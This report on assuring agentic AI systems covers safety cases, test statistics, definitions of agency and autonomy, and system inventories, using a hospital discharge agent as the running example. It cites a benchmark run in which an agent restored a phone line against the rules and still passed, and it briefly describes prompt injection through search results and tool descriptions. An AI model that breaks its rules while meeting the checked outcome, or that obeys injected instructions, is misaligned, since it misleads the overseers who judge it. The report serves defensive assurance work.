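# Safety assurance for agentic AI systems: scope, delegated identity, memory, run-time dependencies and multi-agent coordination

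## What safety assurance is, and what an AI agent is made of

Safety assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, railways and defence equipment, and have begun to do it for artificial intelligence. Agentic AI systems are a recent addition and are difficult to assure. Such a system pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools and permissions delegated by a person or organisation. It may keep memories between jobs, select new tools while it runs, and pass work to other agents. Any of these can make a sound test result a poor guide to the system's later behaviour.

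Safety assurance work produces a written assurance case, which many industries call a "safety case". Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, links its spread in Europe to accidents such as the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail disaster. Safety standards existed before both accidents, but the designers and operators had failed to show that they had considered safety systematically and thoroughly. Operators once had only to comply with a prescribed code, but regulators then began requiring them to argue that their own systems were safe enough and to produce the evidence.

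### Claim, argument and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement, true or false, about a property of the system. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results or field data. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

In an invented example, a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge summaries from ward notes, and a doctor signs each one. The claim is that on the surgical ward, with this version of the model and this prompt, fewer than 1 in 100 drafts leave out a drug allergy that the notes record. The evidence is a test on 520 past cases, picked at random from that ward's files, each with a recorded allergy. Every draft mentioned the allergy. The argument has to connect this evidence to the claim by showing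 that future patients' notes will resemble the old ones, that the person comparing drafts with notes would have spotted an omission, that 520 clean results are enough to support "fewer than 1 in 100", and that the model now in use is the one the hospital tested.

Kelly describes a safety argument without evidence as unfounded, and evidence without an argument as unexplained. Unexplained evidence was a common fault in the safety cases Kelly reviewed. Some contained hundreds of pages of failure analysis with little explanation of how it related to the safety objectives. A company may therefore have a document titled "Safety Case" that is not a safety case. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, expect the same weakness in agentic systems. They reviewed 240 documented test practices and concluded that a test programme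 can meet all its process requirements without showing that a system's behaviour in tests will carry over to the field. They based this conclusion on reasoning from the documents and ran no trials of their own.

A claim that something is safe is close to meaningless without a stated use. Kelly gives the example of a house brick, which is harmless in a wall and dangerous in other places. ASEMS's *Safety Case*, an entry in the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, includes this limit in its definition, under which a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety claim about AI has to specify more. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots and other AI with a physical body, the top-level claim should identify the system and model versions, the range of tasks, the tools, the operating domain, who holds authority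 over what, and the criteria for acceptable risk.

The allergy test shows why such detail matters. Moving the drafting model to a children's ward changes the use, and rewording the prompt changes the configuration. If the ward starts feeding in scans of handwritten notes, the operating conditions change even though the software has not. In each case the 520 results are still true, but only of the earlier use, configuration or conditions. The hospital may not even control the configuration. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier can update a model without notice, so the owner of an application cannot assume that the version it assured will stay the same.

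Calling a system "acceptably" safe also requires someone to decide how much risk is tolerable, because absolute safety is unattainable. Richard and colleagues separate this judgement from the testers' job. Testing generates data, and evaluation judges the data against stated criteria. The decision to put the system into service also depends on need, cost and schedule, and usually belongs to an authority outside the test organisation.

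### The simplest case: a static model

The drafting model is about as easy to assess as any AI system. It is a static model, meaning that its weights (the numbers set during training) stay fixed, it has no memory between uses, and it can only take in text and produce text, not act. A tester can choose the inputs, earlier trials don't affect later ones, and a result remains valid until something in the set-up changes.

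*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, describes how to run such a test. Evaluators first write down what they mean to measure. They set aside a final set of test items that nobody looks at while adjusting prompts and settings. They number each version of the test and record the model version, the company serving it, the code and the settings, so that anyone can trace a score to the exact test that produced it. A fixed rule or a second model then scores each output. If a model does the scoring, evaluators compare a sample of its scores with human ones.

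Even here, "static" describes the model's weights better than its behaviour. Outputs can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words, because of details such as how the provider batches requests. The same model can also have materially different capabilities when served by different providers. The network excludes tests of agents from its document's scope, although it expects many of the document's practices to apply to them.

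If none of the 520 drafts omits the allergy, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the omission rate is below about 0.57%. This assumes that each draft omits the allergy with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of 520 clean drafts is then (1 − *p*)⁵²⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.57%. The result is enough to support the claim that fewer than 1 in 100 drafts omit the allergy. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean trials would be enough for that claim.

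Passing 520 trials without a fault is far too little evidence to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A model that fails at that rate would still pass all 520 about 59% of the time. Kaur compares that rate with one half as high and finds that 520 fault-free trials multiply the odds on the higher rate by 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence at all.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate per output. The clean test does not rule out a failure rate of 0.57%, which would mean roughly one missed allergy a day if the system handles 200 patients with allergies daily. The doctor who signs the summaries may catch these errors, but that would need separate evidence.

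Kaur names two conditions besides sample size. The test inputs must represent those the model will meet in use, and a pass must reflect a general property of the model, not just that it has learned the test. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, makes a related distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. People usually want to know the accuracy on the wider population, which is more uncertain.

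The hospital can therefore say at most that this model version, with these settings and on notes like these, omits recorded allergies at a rate below a stated bound. That claim is modest but useful, and several of the reasons for believing it weaken once the model can act.

### From model to agent

An agent is an AI model together with software that lets it plan, act and observe the result in a loop. People disagree about where agency begins, but the parts are fairly standard. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, divide an agent into three:

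- **Model:** it produces the plan and the choice of next action, as text.
- **Harness:** it runs the loop, turns the model's text into actions and turns the outcomes back into text for the model. It can also hold an action until a person approves it.
- **Scaffold:** it gives the model access to tools, memory and other services.

Usage is loose, and the International Network's glossary gives the name "scaffold" to the framework that manages calls, tools and context together.

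A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as a database search or a booking form. Memory may last for one task, or it may be persistent, meaning that the agent can use stored information in later tasks. Permissions determine what the agent can access or change with its credentials. An agentic system consists of one or more agents and their tools, memory, permissions and surrounding software. Here, words such as "plan" describe an agent's outputs; Reid and colleagues use them without implying that the agent's internal workings resemble human thought.

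In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) follows one task through such a design. An over-temperature alert arrives from an electric service vehicle. The planner, which is often a generative model, hypothesises that recent fast charging in hot weather may have unbalanced the battery cells. It proposes to fetch detailed temperature maps, simulate the vehicle under current conditions and, if the risk is too high, cut the vehicle's power and suggest a service stop. Before anything runs, a verifier checks the hypothesis against known faults and the proposed tool calls against policy. A gateway then checks the parameters and runs the simulation in isolation from the real vehicle. The result comes back as an observation. If the predicted risk exceeds the limit, a supervising component authorises the power cut, which is reversible, and raises an urgent ticket. If any check fails,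 the agent takes no action and hands the case to a human with a short explanation.

This is a design sketch, without measurements from a working fleet. It is still useful to an assessor because it shows that the model only makes proposals, which other software carries out. Ordinary software tests can show whether the gateway refuses a malformed command, but judging whether the planner's hypothesis was sensible requires different evidence.

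### What counts as a run

For a static model the thing to judge is one output. For an agent it is the whole course of a task, from start to stop, which engineers call a run or trajectory. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, write it as

τ = ((s₀, a₀, m₀), (s₁, a₁, m₁), …, (s_T, a_T, m_T))

Each bracket is one step. The state *s* covers everything relevant about the system and its surroundings at that moment, including memory contents and the condition of outside systems, though the agent may see only part of it. The action *a* may be a tool call, a message, a handover to another agent or the decision to stop. The record *m* lists details of the step, such as the tool, time, version, evidence and who took over. It needs only enough detail for someone to reconstruct why the step happened and what it caused. A single test of the drafting model fits the same notation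 with T = 0, since it has one input, one output and one log entry, and nothing carries over to the next test.

The longer sequence matters because a run can end well and still be unacceptable. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, describes a customer-service run from a public telecom benchmark. The agent read that the contract for a phone line had ended, but restored the line anyway, against the rules. It received a passing score because the benchmark checked the outcome rather than the steps the agent took.

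Huang also says that a claim about runs must hold the deployment fixed, meaning the model and its settings, the prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions, and the environment, which includes the users and the mix of tasks. A change to any of these may change the runs. A claim about how often something goes wrong must also specify the mix of tasks it assumes, which a published set of recorded runs does not supply by itself.

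### A constructed example: the hospital discharge agent

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) illustrates its method with a system that prepares patients to leave hospital. A coordinating agent divides the work among three others: one reconciles medication lists, one deals with insurers and bookings, and one drafts instructions for the patient. The agents may read charts and compare lists on their own, but drafts go to a clinician for approval. No agent may sign a discharge order or alter a standing medication order, and the system may not keep patient details after the episode of care without authorisation.

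The following version is constructed. It borrows the setting, loosens the rules, and uses invented numbers. A nurse starts a run for one patient. The agent reads the patient's records, orders medicines, books transport and writes to the family doctor. It works with three other agents, which handle pharmacy, transport and community care. One run might go like this:

| Step | State | Action | Record |
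|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The nurse has asked for a discharge tomorrow; memories from earlier runs are available | Open the patient's record | Time, nurse, account, record number |
| 1 | The record shows a new blood thinner and a penicillin allergy | Order a week's supply through the pharmacy agent | Order number, tool version, reply |
| 2 | The pharmacy agent has confirmed; the patient cannot manage stairs | Book transport through the transport agent | Booking number, message sent |
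| 3 | Transport is due at 2 p.m.; the patient lives alone | Ask the community care agent for a home visit | Request, reply |
| 4 | The visit has a date | Write to the family doctor | Letter, recipient, entries used |
| 5 | The letter has gone | Store a memory: this ward's transport is easier to book before noon | Text of the memory, source |
| 6 | No task is open | Report to the nurse and stop | End time, summary |

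The state column shows only what reached the agent. If a doctor changed the blood-thinner dose at the bedside just before step 1 and has not yet typed it in, the order is wrong, but a log of the run would show no error. Huang notes, for the phone lines, that a rule about what the records show matches a rule about what is actually the case only if the records are available and up to date.

The agent completes 200 runs a day, or 73,000 a year, so a fault that affects 1 run in 1,000 would occur about every five days. It keeps memories between runs. Besides its standard tools, it has eight optional ones that it can call when a case seems to need them. It reaches patient records through a service account, a login that belongs to the software rather than to a member of staff. That account can open 4,000 records, while the nurse who starts the run is allowed to open 12.

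## Deciding whether a system counts as agentic

The hospital discharge agent is an easy case, since it plans, acts on the results and remembers things between runs. Many products called agents do far less. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed how researchers evaluate agents and found no standard definition. They point out that people use the word for a system that calls a tool, for one that pursues a goal over many steps and for one that adapts over time, although each needs a different kind of evaluation. OpenAI's definition stresses that the system completes tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's stresses that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. A product that always runs the same five steps could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

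### Four working definitions

Six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026). It defines an agentic system as one or more agents that rely on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and act. Compared with an ordinary language-model system, an agentic system can accomplish underspecified objectives, act autonomously, pursue goals and make long-term plans. The definition excludes a hand-written script, however much damage it could do, because the script does not rely on an AI model. It is less clear whether a system must have all the other capabilities to count as agentic. Underspecified objectives and long-term plans can hardly be strict conditions, because the agencies also describe repetitive, well-defined tasks as suitable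 work for agentic AI.

Reid and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it has a loop of planning, acting and observing. This excludes what they call an LLM workflow, in which a language model (LLM) does some of the work but the system never adapts its strategy to results. They accept that self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation also have agentic loops, and the test alone would make even a thermostat a borderline case. They limit their study to agents built on language models because those are general-purpose.

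In US federal documents an AI agent is now an "SI agent", because an executive order of September 2026 replaced "AI" with "super intelligence". NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines SI agents as systems that can take in information, interact with their surroundings and act on their own towards a stated goal. They typically contain a generative model and software that gives it tools for a range of "discretionary actions". Despite the name, the definition doesn't require superhuman ability. It also sets no minimum number of steps and doesn't mention memory, so a system that takes only one well-chosen action could qualify.

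Mirto and colleagues separate the question of what an agent is from the question of what needs an agent's kind of assurance. Their standard agentic system has three properties: it keeps state from step to step, it acts on its surroundings, and its relevant behaviour is a whole run. But they argue that any one of five features is enough to call for assurance throughout the system's life, provided that it acts consequentially, meaning that it affects workflows, infrastructure or physical processes. The features are:

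- planning across steps
- calling tools and receiving feedback
- carrying state forward
- interacting with an outside environment in a closed loop
- coordinating several autonomous components

"State" here includes the progress of a single job, so it is broader than memory that survives between runs. Nothing in the list requires a language model. The rule is the paper's own proposal. It began as a way to choose papers for a literature review, where a broad rule does little harm.

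### Automated does not mean agentic

A system is automated when it carries out a step without a person, however that step was chosen. Engineers graded automation long before language models existed, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea machines.

Suppose a hospital runs a script every night that cancels the outpatient appointments of anyone whose record says "deceased". The script always follows this rule, which a programmer wrote. If a clerk ticks the wrong box, a living patient misses a cancer check. The script is not agentic by most of the definitions above, but it still needs assurance, meaning evidence that the rule does what its author intended, that the tick box is reliable enough, and that someone will notice a wrong cancellation in time. Because the rule is fixed,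 a tester can at least list every branch and try each one.

European law draws two further distinctions, but neither separates agents from other systems. The EU's AI Act applies to an "AI system", which Article 3(1) defines as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat inference as essential. Software that only executes rules written by people does not qualify, so the cancellation script is not an AI system under the Act.

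In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission confirms that "AI agent" has no legal definition and argues that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are enough to cover agents. The Commission sets a low bar for autonomy, which a system meets if it generates the output by itself, even if a person has to supply every input. A static model that drafts discharge summaries therefore counts as an AI system, and autonomy in this sense cannot distinguish it from an agent.

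The boundary of "AI system" is awkward. The guidelines count early medical expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge that doctors encoded by hand, as AI, but exclude a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions with a fixed formula. Such a program can therefore have an agentic loop, as Reid and colleagues use the term, without being an AI system. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the guidelines do not help the people who must apply the definition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

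The second line comes from data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains "automated" as "without human intervention" in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. Whether the article applies does not depend on the software being AI or an agent. A fixed script that refuses someone a benefit can fall under it, whereas an agent that prepares the file for an official who really makes the decision may not. The wording could still change, because EU legislators were negotiating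 amendments to the GDPR in July 2026, according to the campaign group EDRi in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

### Degrees of agency

A yes-or-no definition puts a timid agent and a reckless one in the same class. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead grade a system from 0 to 5 on four properties:

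- Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. At level 3 the system does most tasks independently but relies on its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, for critical decisions.
- Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and change it.
- Goal complexity runs from a single direct aim, through goals that the system must break into parts, to goals that it generates for itself.
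- Generality is the breadth of tasks it can handle, from one game to everything a human mind can do.

The result is a profile of four scores, for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. ChatGPT-3.5 without tools scores 2, 2, 3 and 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores 3, 3, 4 and 3, and a Waymo self-driving car scores 4, 4, 4 and 2. A plain chatbot has a fair amount of agency on this scale, scoring higher than the Go-playing program AlphaGo on every property except autonomy. Tools can raise a system's scores even when the underlying model stays the same, so an assessor has to grade the deployed system.

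Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a system's efficacy by combining the size of its impact with the kind of environment it works in. Their grid amounts to adding 1, 2 or 3 for constrained, intermediate or comprehensive impact to 0 for a simulated environment, 1 for one where humans carry out the effects, or 2 for a physical one. A system that can only observe scores 0 in every environment. A program with complete control of a simulation therefore scores 3, the same as a robot that can make a few small movements beside a patient, although only the robot can hurt anyone. The grid also has no obvious place for software that changes a medication order with no human in between and no physical body. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the grid as a heuristic that needs analysis for each sector, and an assessor should treat it as no more than that.

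*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades only autonomy, based on the user's role. At level 1, the user is an operator, who directs the work while the agent helps on request. At level 2, the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and can take over at any time. At level 3, the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for advice while leading the work. The user can request changes but may have no way to take direct control. At level 4, the user is an approver, whom the agent consults only in specified risky situations. At level 5, the user can only observe.

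In this scheme, the autonomy level is a design choice, separate from what the agent is capable of. A strong agent that must ask before every action has low autonomy. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, defined here as the capacity to act, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. The discharge agent as built has a level 5 user, because the nurse starts the run and then reads a report. Making it wait for a clinician to approve each medicine order would move it towards level 4 without any change to the model or tools. The scheme also allows a "user" to be another AI agent, so an assessor could wrongly take a level 4 approval step as proof that a human approves the agent's actions.

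A graded scale still needs a cut-off if somebody has to decide which systems are in scope. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, set one in order to catalogue deployed agents. A system had to satisfy all four of their agency criteria:

- at least intermediate autonomy
- pursuit of high-level goals, which in practice meant at least three tool calls made reliably without step-by-step instructions
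- the power to change its environment, which meant write access to a computer and a choice of tools
- enough generality to cope with underspecified instructions and new tasks

Of 95 candidate systems, 30 remained after further tests of public impact and availability. These cut-offs are more exact than the previous year's, because the decision graph in *The AI Agent Index* (2025) ended with a step that let its compilers admit systems at their discretion. The newer 2025 version equates its autonomy threshold with level 2 on Feng's scale, but describes it in wording that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use for their level 3. A contract that asks for "level 3 autonomy" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the scale.

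### The trouble with broad and narrow definitions

Broad definitions include ordinary software. If any system with a feedback loop counts as agentic, the hospital must assess its heating controls and its stock-ordering script in the same way as the discharge agent, even though familiar tests already cover the first two well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that applying identical standards to very different systems leads to needless barriers in some places and dangerous gaps in others.

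Narrow definitions encourage suppliers to relabel their products so that they don't count as agentic. The six cyber agencies advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so a supplier whose agent orders medicines has a reason to call it "workflow automation". A developer could also get under the Index's numerical threshold by bundling three tool calls into one. This argument rests on incentives and doesn't establish how often suppliers behave this way. Staufer and colleagues sensibly judged products by what they can do, regardless of how their makers advertise them, so they included Claude Code, which is advertised as a coding agent but can do general work through code.

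The best reply to both complaints is to base the depth of assurance on the consequences of a system's actions. Khoo, Foo and Lee propose something close to this for organisations that run many agents in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. They break each system down into the actions it can take by itself, such as executing code or making payments, and apply stricter controls to the riskier systems and lighter ones to the rest. EU policy is moving in a similar direction, as the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI cover linked agentic systems when their actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Under such a rule, a supplier gains little by relabelling its software, since a wrong medicine order does the same harm whatever the software is called.

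This does shift some of the disagreement to what counts as "consequential". Mirto and colleagues set no numerical threshold for it, and an owner can understate a system's harm as easily as its agency. Permission to alter one medication order may matter more than permission to read ten databases, so counting capabilities is not a safe substitute for judging harm. Someone other than the supplier should therefore judge the harm and record the reasons.

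Assessors can use the possible harm to decide how much evidence to demand, but they need to look at the system's features to decide what kind. The cancellation script and the discharge agent could both seriously harm a patient. A tester can work through the script's branches, but nobody can list every run the agent might produce.

### Five questions and six cases

The following questions combine the two considerations. The second and third are about the loop, the fourth is about write access and the user's role, and the fifth is about features that make past tests less informative.

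1. What harm could a wrong output or action do, and could anyone undo it in time?
2. Does a model choose the next step while the system runs, or did a person fix the steps beforehand?
3. Does the system receive the result of one action before it selects the next?
4. Can it change anything outside itself without a person approving or carrying out the change?
5. Can information from earlier uses, or from other agents, alter what it does now?

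A system is an agent if the answers to questions 2 and 3 are both yes. If the answer to question 1 is serious, the assessor needs evidence about any feature that gets a yes in the other questions, even if the system is not an agent. If all four are no, the assessor can judge the outputs for given inputs, as with a static model, in as much depth as the answer to question 1 requires.

The table applies several of the definitions to six cases. The entries are judgements about typical designs, and a different configuration could change them.

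| Case | Loop around a language model | US definition of an SI agent | All four agency criteria of the 2025 Index | Any one feature, if consequential | AI system under the EU Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed document pipeline | No | Doubtful | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rule-based office bot | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Chatbot with search | Yes, if it can search again after reading the results | Arguable | No | Yes | Yes |
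| Chatbot with memory, no tools | No | No | No | Only if its history matters to safety | Yes |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital discharge agent | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |

Mirto and colleagues list among the architectures of agentic systems a document pipeline that extracts findings from clinical records, classifies their urgency and drafts a note, always in that order. Reid and colleagues would call it a workflow, because no result ever changes the plan. The label makes little difference to the tests the pipeline needs. If the first stage misses a finding, the omission carries through the later stages unnoticed, so the assessor needs end-to-end tests as well as a test of each stage. The assessor doesn't need evidence about how the system chooses tools. That would change if the supplier let the model decide which document to open next based on what it had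 just read. The answers to questions 2 and 3 would then become yes, even if the product's name and screens stayed the same.

The office bot logs in to a finance system, copies invoice totals and pays any bill below a limit. It checks whether each payment went through and retries if it did not. People wrote all its rules, so it falls outside the AI Act and the cyber agencies' definition. It still has a closed loop with an outside system, and it spends money with nobody watching. An assessor should therefore examine its login and payment limit as closely as an agent's, although its decisions need only ordinary software tests.

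If the search chatbot's model reads the first results and decides to search again, there is a loop, and the chatbot is an agent with very little power. If the software always runs one query and summarises the results, there is no loop. Staufer and colleagues distinguish chatbots with web search, which mostly retrieve and summarise, from agents that work mainly by operating a browser. A search chatbot cannot alter a record, but the cyber agencies warn that web search can bring in prompt injection, which is instructions hidden in the material that the model then follows. How deeply to test for that depends on the reader, because a wrong dose that a nurse acts on could be fatal, while a wrong visiting hour is only a nuisance.

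A system with memory but no tools is harder to classify. A chatbot might answer patients' questions about their medicines and remember each conversation. If a patient mentions a daily dose of 5 mg in March and the doctor halves it in May, the chatbot may still base its advice on the old dose in June. Most definitions exclude this chatbot because it only replies, and Mirto and colleagues place a similar system in a boundary zone. A tester who starts every trial with an empty memory will never see this fault, but asking the fifth question will reveal it.

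Everyone agrees that a coding agent counts as agentic. Only the Index excludes coding-only tools such as GitHub Copilot, because it separately requires products to be general-purpose. Mirto and colleagues describe a coding agent that searches a code index, runs an error checker, consults a planning model and sometimes hands work to a test program. The same bug report can lead it to make different sequences of calls on different days. The first and fourth questions matter most in deciding how much assurance a coding agent needs. An agent that proposes a patch in an isolated copy, for a programmer to review, needs far less than one that releases its own changes to a hospital's prescribing software.

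All the answers for the discharge agent indicate that assuring it will be demanding. A wrong order for a blood thinner could reach the patient before anyone notices, the model chooses each step based on the last, and stored memories and three other agents can influence it. The cyber agencies' advice to keep agentic AI to low-risk tasks counts against using it in this form. If the hospital required a clinician to approve medicine orders, the answer to question 4 would change only for medicines. The agent would still book transport, arrange home visits and send letters to the family doctor without anyone checking first.

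## Drawing the system boundary and writing down what is delegated

If the hospital required a clinician to approve medicine orders, it would change what it delegates to the discharge agent without changing the model. To judge such a change, an assessor needs to know everything that takes part in a run, how much of it the assurance case covers, and what the agent may do on its own authority.

### Listing the parts

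Many software suppliers provide a software bill of materials, which lists the packages in a product. Newer versions for AI also list models and training data. Dutta and Moharir (2026) argue in *AgentRiskBOM* that neither kind is enough for an agent. A package list might include a browser library, for example, but not show whether the agent can send an email without approval. Their format adds fields for autonomy, tool permissions, memory, credentials, approvals and logs. They scored it at 14 out of 16 on a set of features they chose themselves, against 1 to 2 for the older kinds of list. The older lists score zero on 13 of those features, so the gap is less impressive than it looks, but the fields still make a useful checklist.

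The inventory below covers the discharge agent. The owners named in it are invented. For each item, the assessor asks who controls it, whether it can change without notice and how it could cause harm.

| Item | In the discharge agent | Who controls it | Change without notice? | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One version of a hosted language model | Model supplier | Yes, unless the contract fixes the version | Wrong choice of action |
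| Prompts | Instructions for planning a discharge | Hospital IT team | No, if every edit needs sign-off | A missing rule about allergies |
| Harness and scaffold | The loop, and any hold for approval | Software supplier | Yes, through updates | An order goes out despite a hold |
| Tools | Standard tools and eight optional ones | Hospital and several suppliers | Yes | A dose field changes its meaning |
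| Data sources | Patient records and ward lists | Ward staff | Yes, every hour | An old dose |
| Memory store | Notes from earlier runs | Hospital, though the agent writes the notes | Yes, after any run | A wrong note affects later patients |
| Credentials | Service account that opens 4,000 records | Hospital identity team | Yes, if someone widens its role | Access to the wrong patient's record |
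| Other agents | Pharmacy, transport and community care | Their own operators | Yes | A wrong or repeated order |
| People who approve | Nobody at present | Ward managers | Yes, with each shift | Approval without reading |
| Outside systems | Pharmacy stock, bookings, family doctors' inboxes | Their owners | Yes | A letter that nobody can recall |

The hospital should worry most about items that someone else controls, that can change without notice and that can harm a patient. Several of the tools meet all three conditions. For each of these, the hospital can lock the version, check for changes while the system runs, or require approval for whatever the tool affects. If it can do none of these things, it should remove the tool.

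An item needs more than a name to identify it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording the model version, the connected tool servers and a hash of the system prompt each time it loads. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any edit to the file changes the code. The survey makes a hash of the initial memory optional. That may suit an agent that starts each job afresh, but the discharge agent keeps adding notes to its memory, so by Friday the memory will no longer match a hash from Monday. An assessor would need dated copies of the memory.

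Tools need the most detail in the inventory. Many agents find and call external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which programs called MCP servers provide the tools. These servers also give the agent plain-language descriptions of the tools, which affect how it plans and which tools it chooses (*MCP Pitfall Lab*, 2026). A supplier can therefore change what the agent does by rewording a description, without changing the tool's code. The inventory should record permissions too, because many MCP servers run as part of the agent on the same machine and inherit the agent's operating-system privileges (*AgentBound*, 2025). A tool for looking up bus times could then open any file that the agent can.

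### A narrow or a wide boundary

The narrowest assured system is the agent alone, with its model, prompts, harness and memory. Testers replace everything else with stand-ins, such as a dummy pharmacy that accepts every order. These tests are cheap and repeatable, and a supplier can run them once for many hospitals. The widest assured system is the whole workflow, from the ward notes to the medicine in the patient's bag, including the staff and the three other agents.

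A narrow boundary hides what happens between the parts. *What is a Baseline?*, from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, describes how the spread of a failure depends on the system's layout. If a central agent coordinates the others, the system can contain a failure in one of them, but a fault in the central agent may affect them all. Suppose the discharge agent gets the discharge date wrong. The pharmacy, the drivers and the community nurses will all work to the wrong date, but a test of the agent alone would record only one error. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, treat safety as a property of the whole workflow for a similar reason. Untrusted data that enters through one tool can harm a user elsewhere in the system.

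A wider boundary takes more work to maintain. If each of the ten items in the table changed twice a year, an assurance case covering all of them would have to reflect 20 changes a year, or about one every 18 days. A case covering only the model, prompts, harness and memory would have to reflect eight. Testing across a wide boundary also requires realistic copies of other people's systems and agreement from more owners. Mirto and colleagues expect the cost of assurance to grow rapidly as a deployment takes in more tools, people and organisations.

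The hospital can set the boundary separately for each safety claim by tracing the harmful action back to the information it depends on and forward to its effect on a patient. For a wrong dose of blood thinner, the boundary includes the patient's record, the ordering tool, the pharmacy agent and whoever hands over the medicine, but not the transport booking. Some organisations may refuse to let the hospital test their parts of the system. The hospital can leave such a part outside the boundary, but the assurance case should then record the assumptions made about that part, who is responsible for it and how staff would notice if an assumption were false.

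### Five mismatches with ordinary testing

Mirto and colleagues identify five mismatches between the assumptions of ordinary component testing and the behaviour of agentic systems. They label the mismatches determinacy, decomposition, specification, environment and time.

The determinacy mismatch arises because the same starting point can lead to different runs. Given the same test patient twice, the discharge agent might book transport first in one run and the home visit first in the other. Either order is acceptable, so a tester can't mark a run by comparing it with a stored answer. It works better to check each run against a rule, such as that the agent must read the allergy list before it orders any medicine, whatever the order of the other steps.

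Decomposition concerns the inference that a system is sound because its parts are. In a hypothetical case from Mirto and colleagues, a patient reports a new symptom after an operation. The agent fetches kidney test results that are 105 minutes old, although the hospital's limit for medication decisions is 60 minutes. It classes the symptom as routine and drafts advice on changing the medication without contacting a clinician. The follow-up task then misses the nurses' shift handover. Each component could have passed its own tests, because the records tool returned well-formed data, the classifier met its accuracy target on its test set and the message was fluent. Mirto and colleagues invented the limit and the defects to illustrate a mechanism, and they acknowledge that evidence about whole runs from deployed clinical agents is scarce.

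Goals such as "escalate appropriately" create a specification mismatch because they give a tester nothing definite to check. Suppose a patient who lives alone is due to go home on Friday, and the earliest home visit is on Tuesday. Whether the agent should tell a doctor depends on the patient's condition, the family and the weekend cover. The hospital can write and test a partial rule, for instance that any gap of more than 24 hours goes to a clinician. For cases outside the rule, clinicians would still have to read sample runs and judge them.

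Test environments also tend to have fewer delays than real ones. A dummy pharmacy agent replies at once, while the real one might take 20 minutes on a busy afternoon. If the discharge agent assumes that no reply means the order failed and orders again, the patient could receive two weeks' supply of a blood thinner instead of one. Tests won't reveal this problem unless they include delayed replies.

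The time mismatch is that evidence goes out of date. The agent might pass every test in March, and in June the pharmacy's supplier might change the dose field from milligrams to tablets. An agent that still enters "5" for 5 mg would then order five tablets. Mirto and colleagues find three recurring sources of this problem: changes to tools, changes in memory or retrieved information, and shifts in the workload or surroundings. Only 14 of the 262 papers in their review focused mainly on whether evidence stays valid over time, although this count does not measure how good the methods are.

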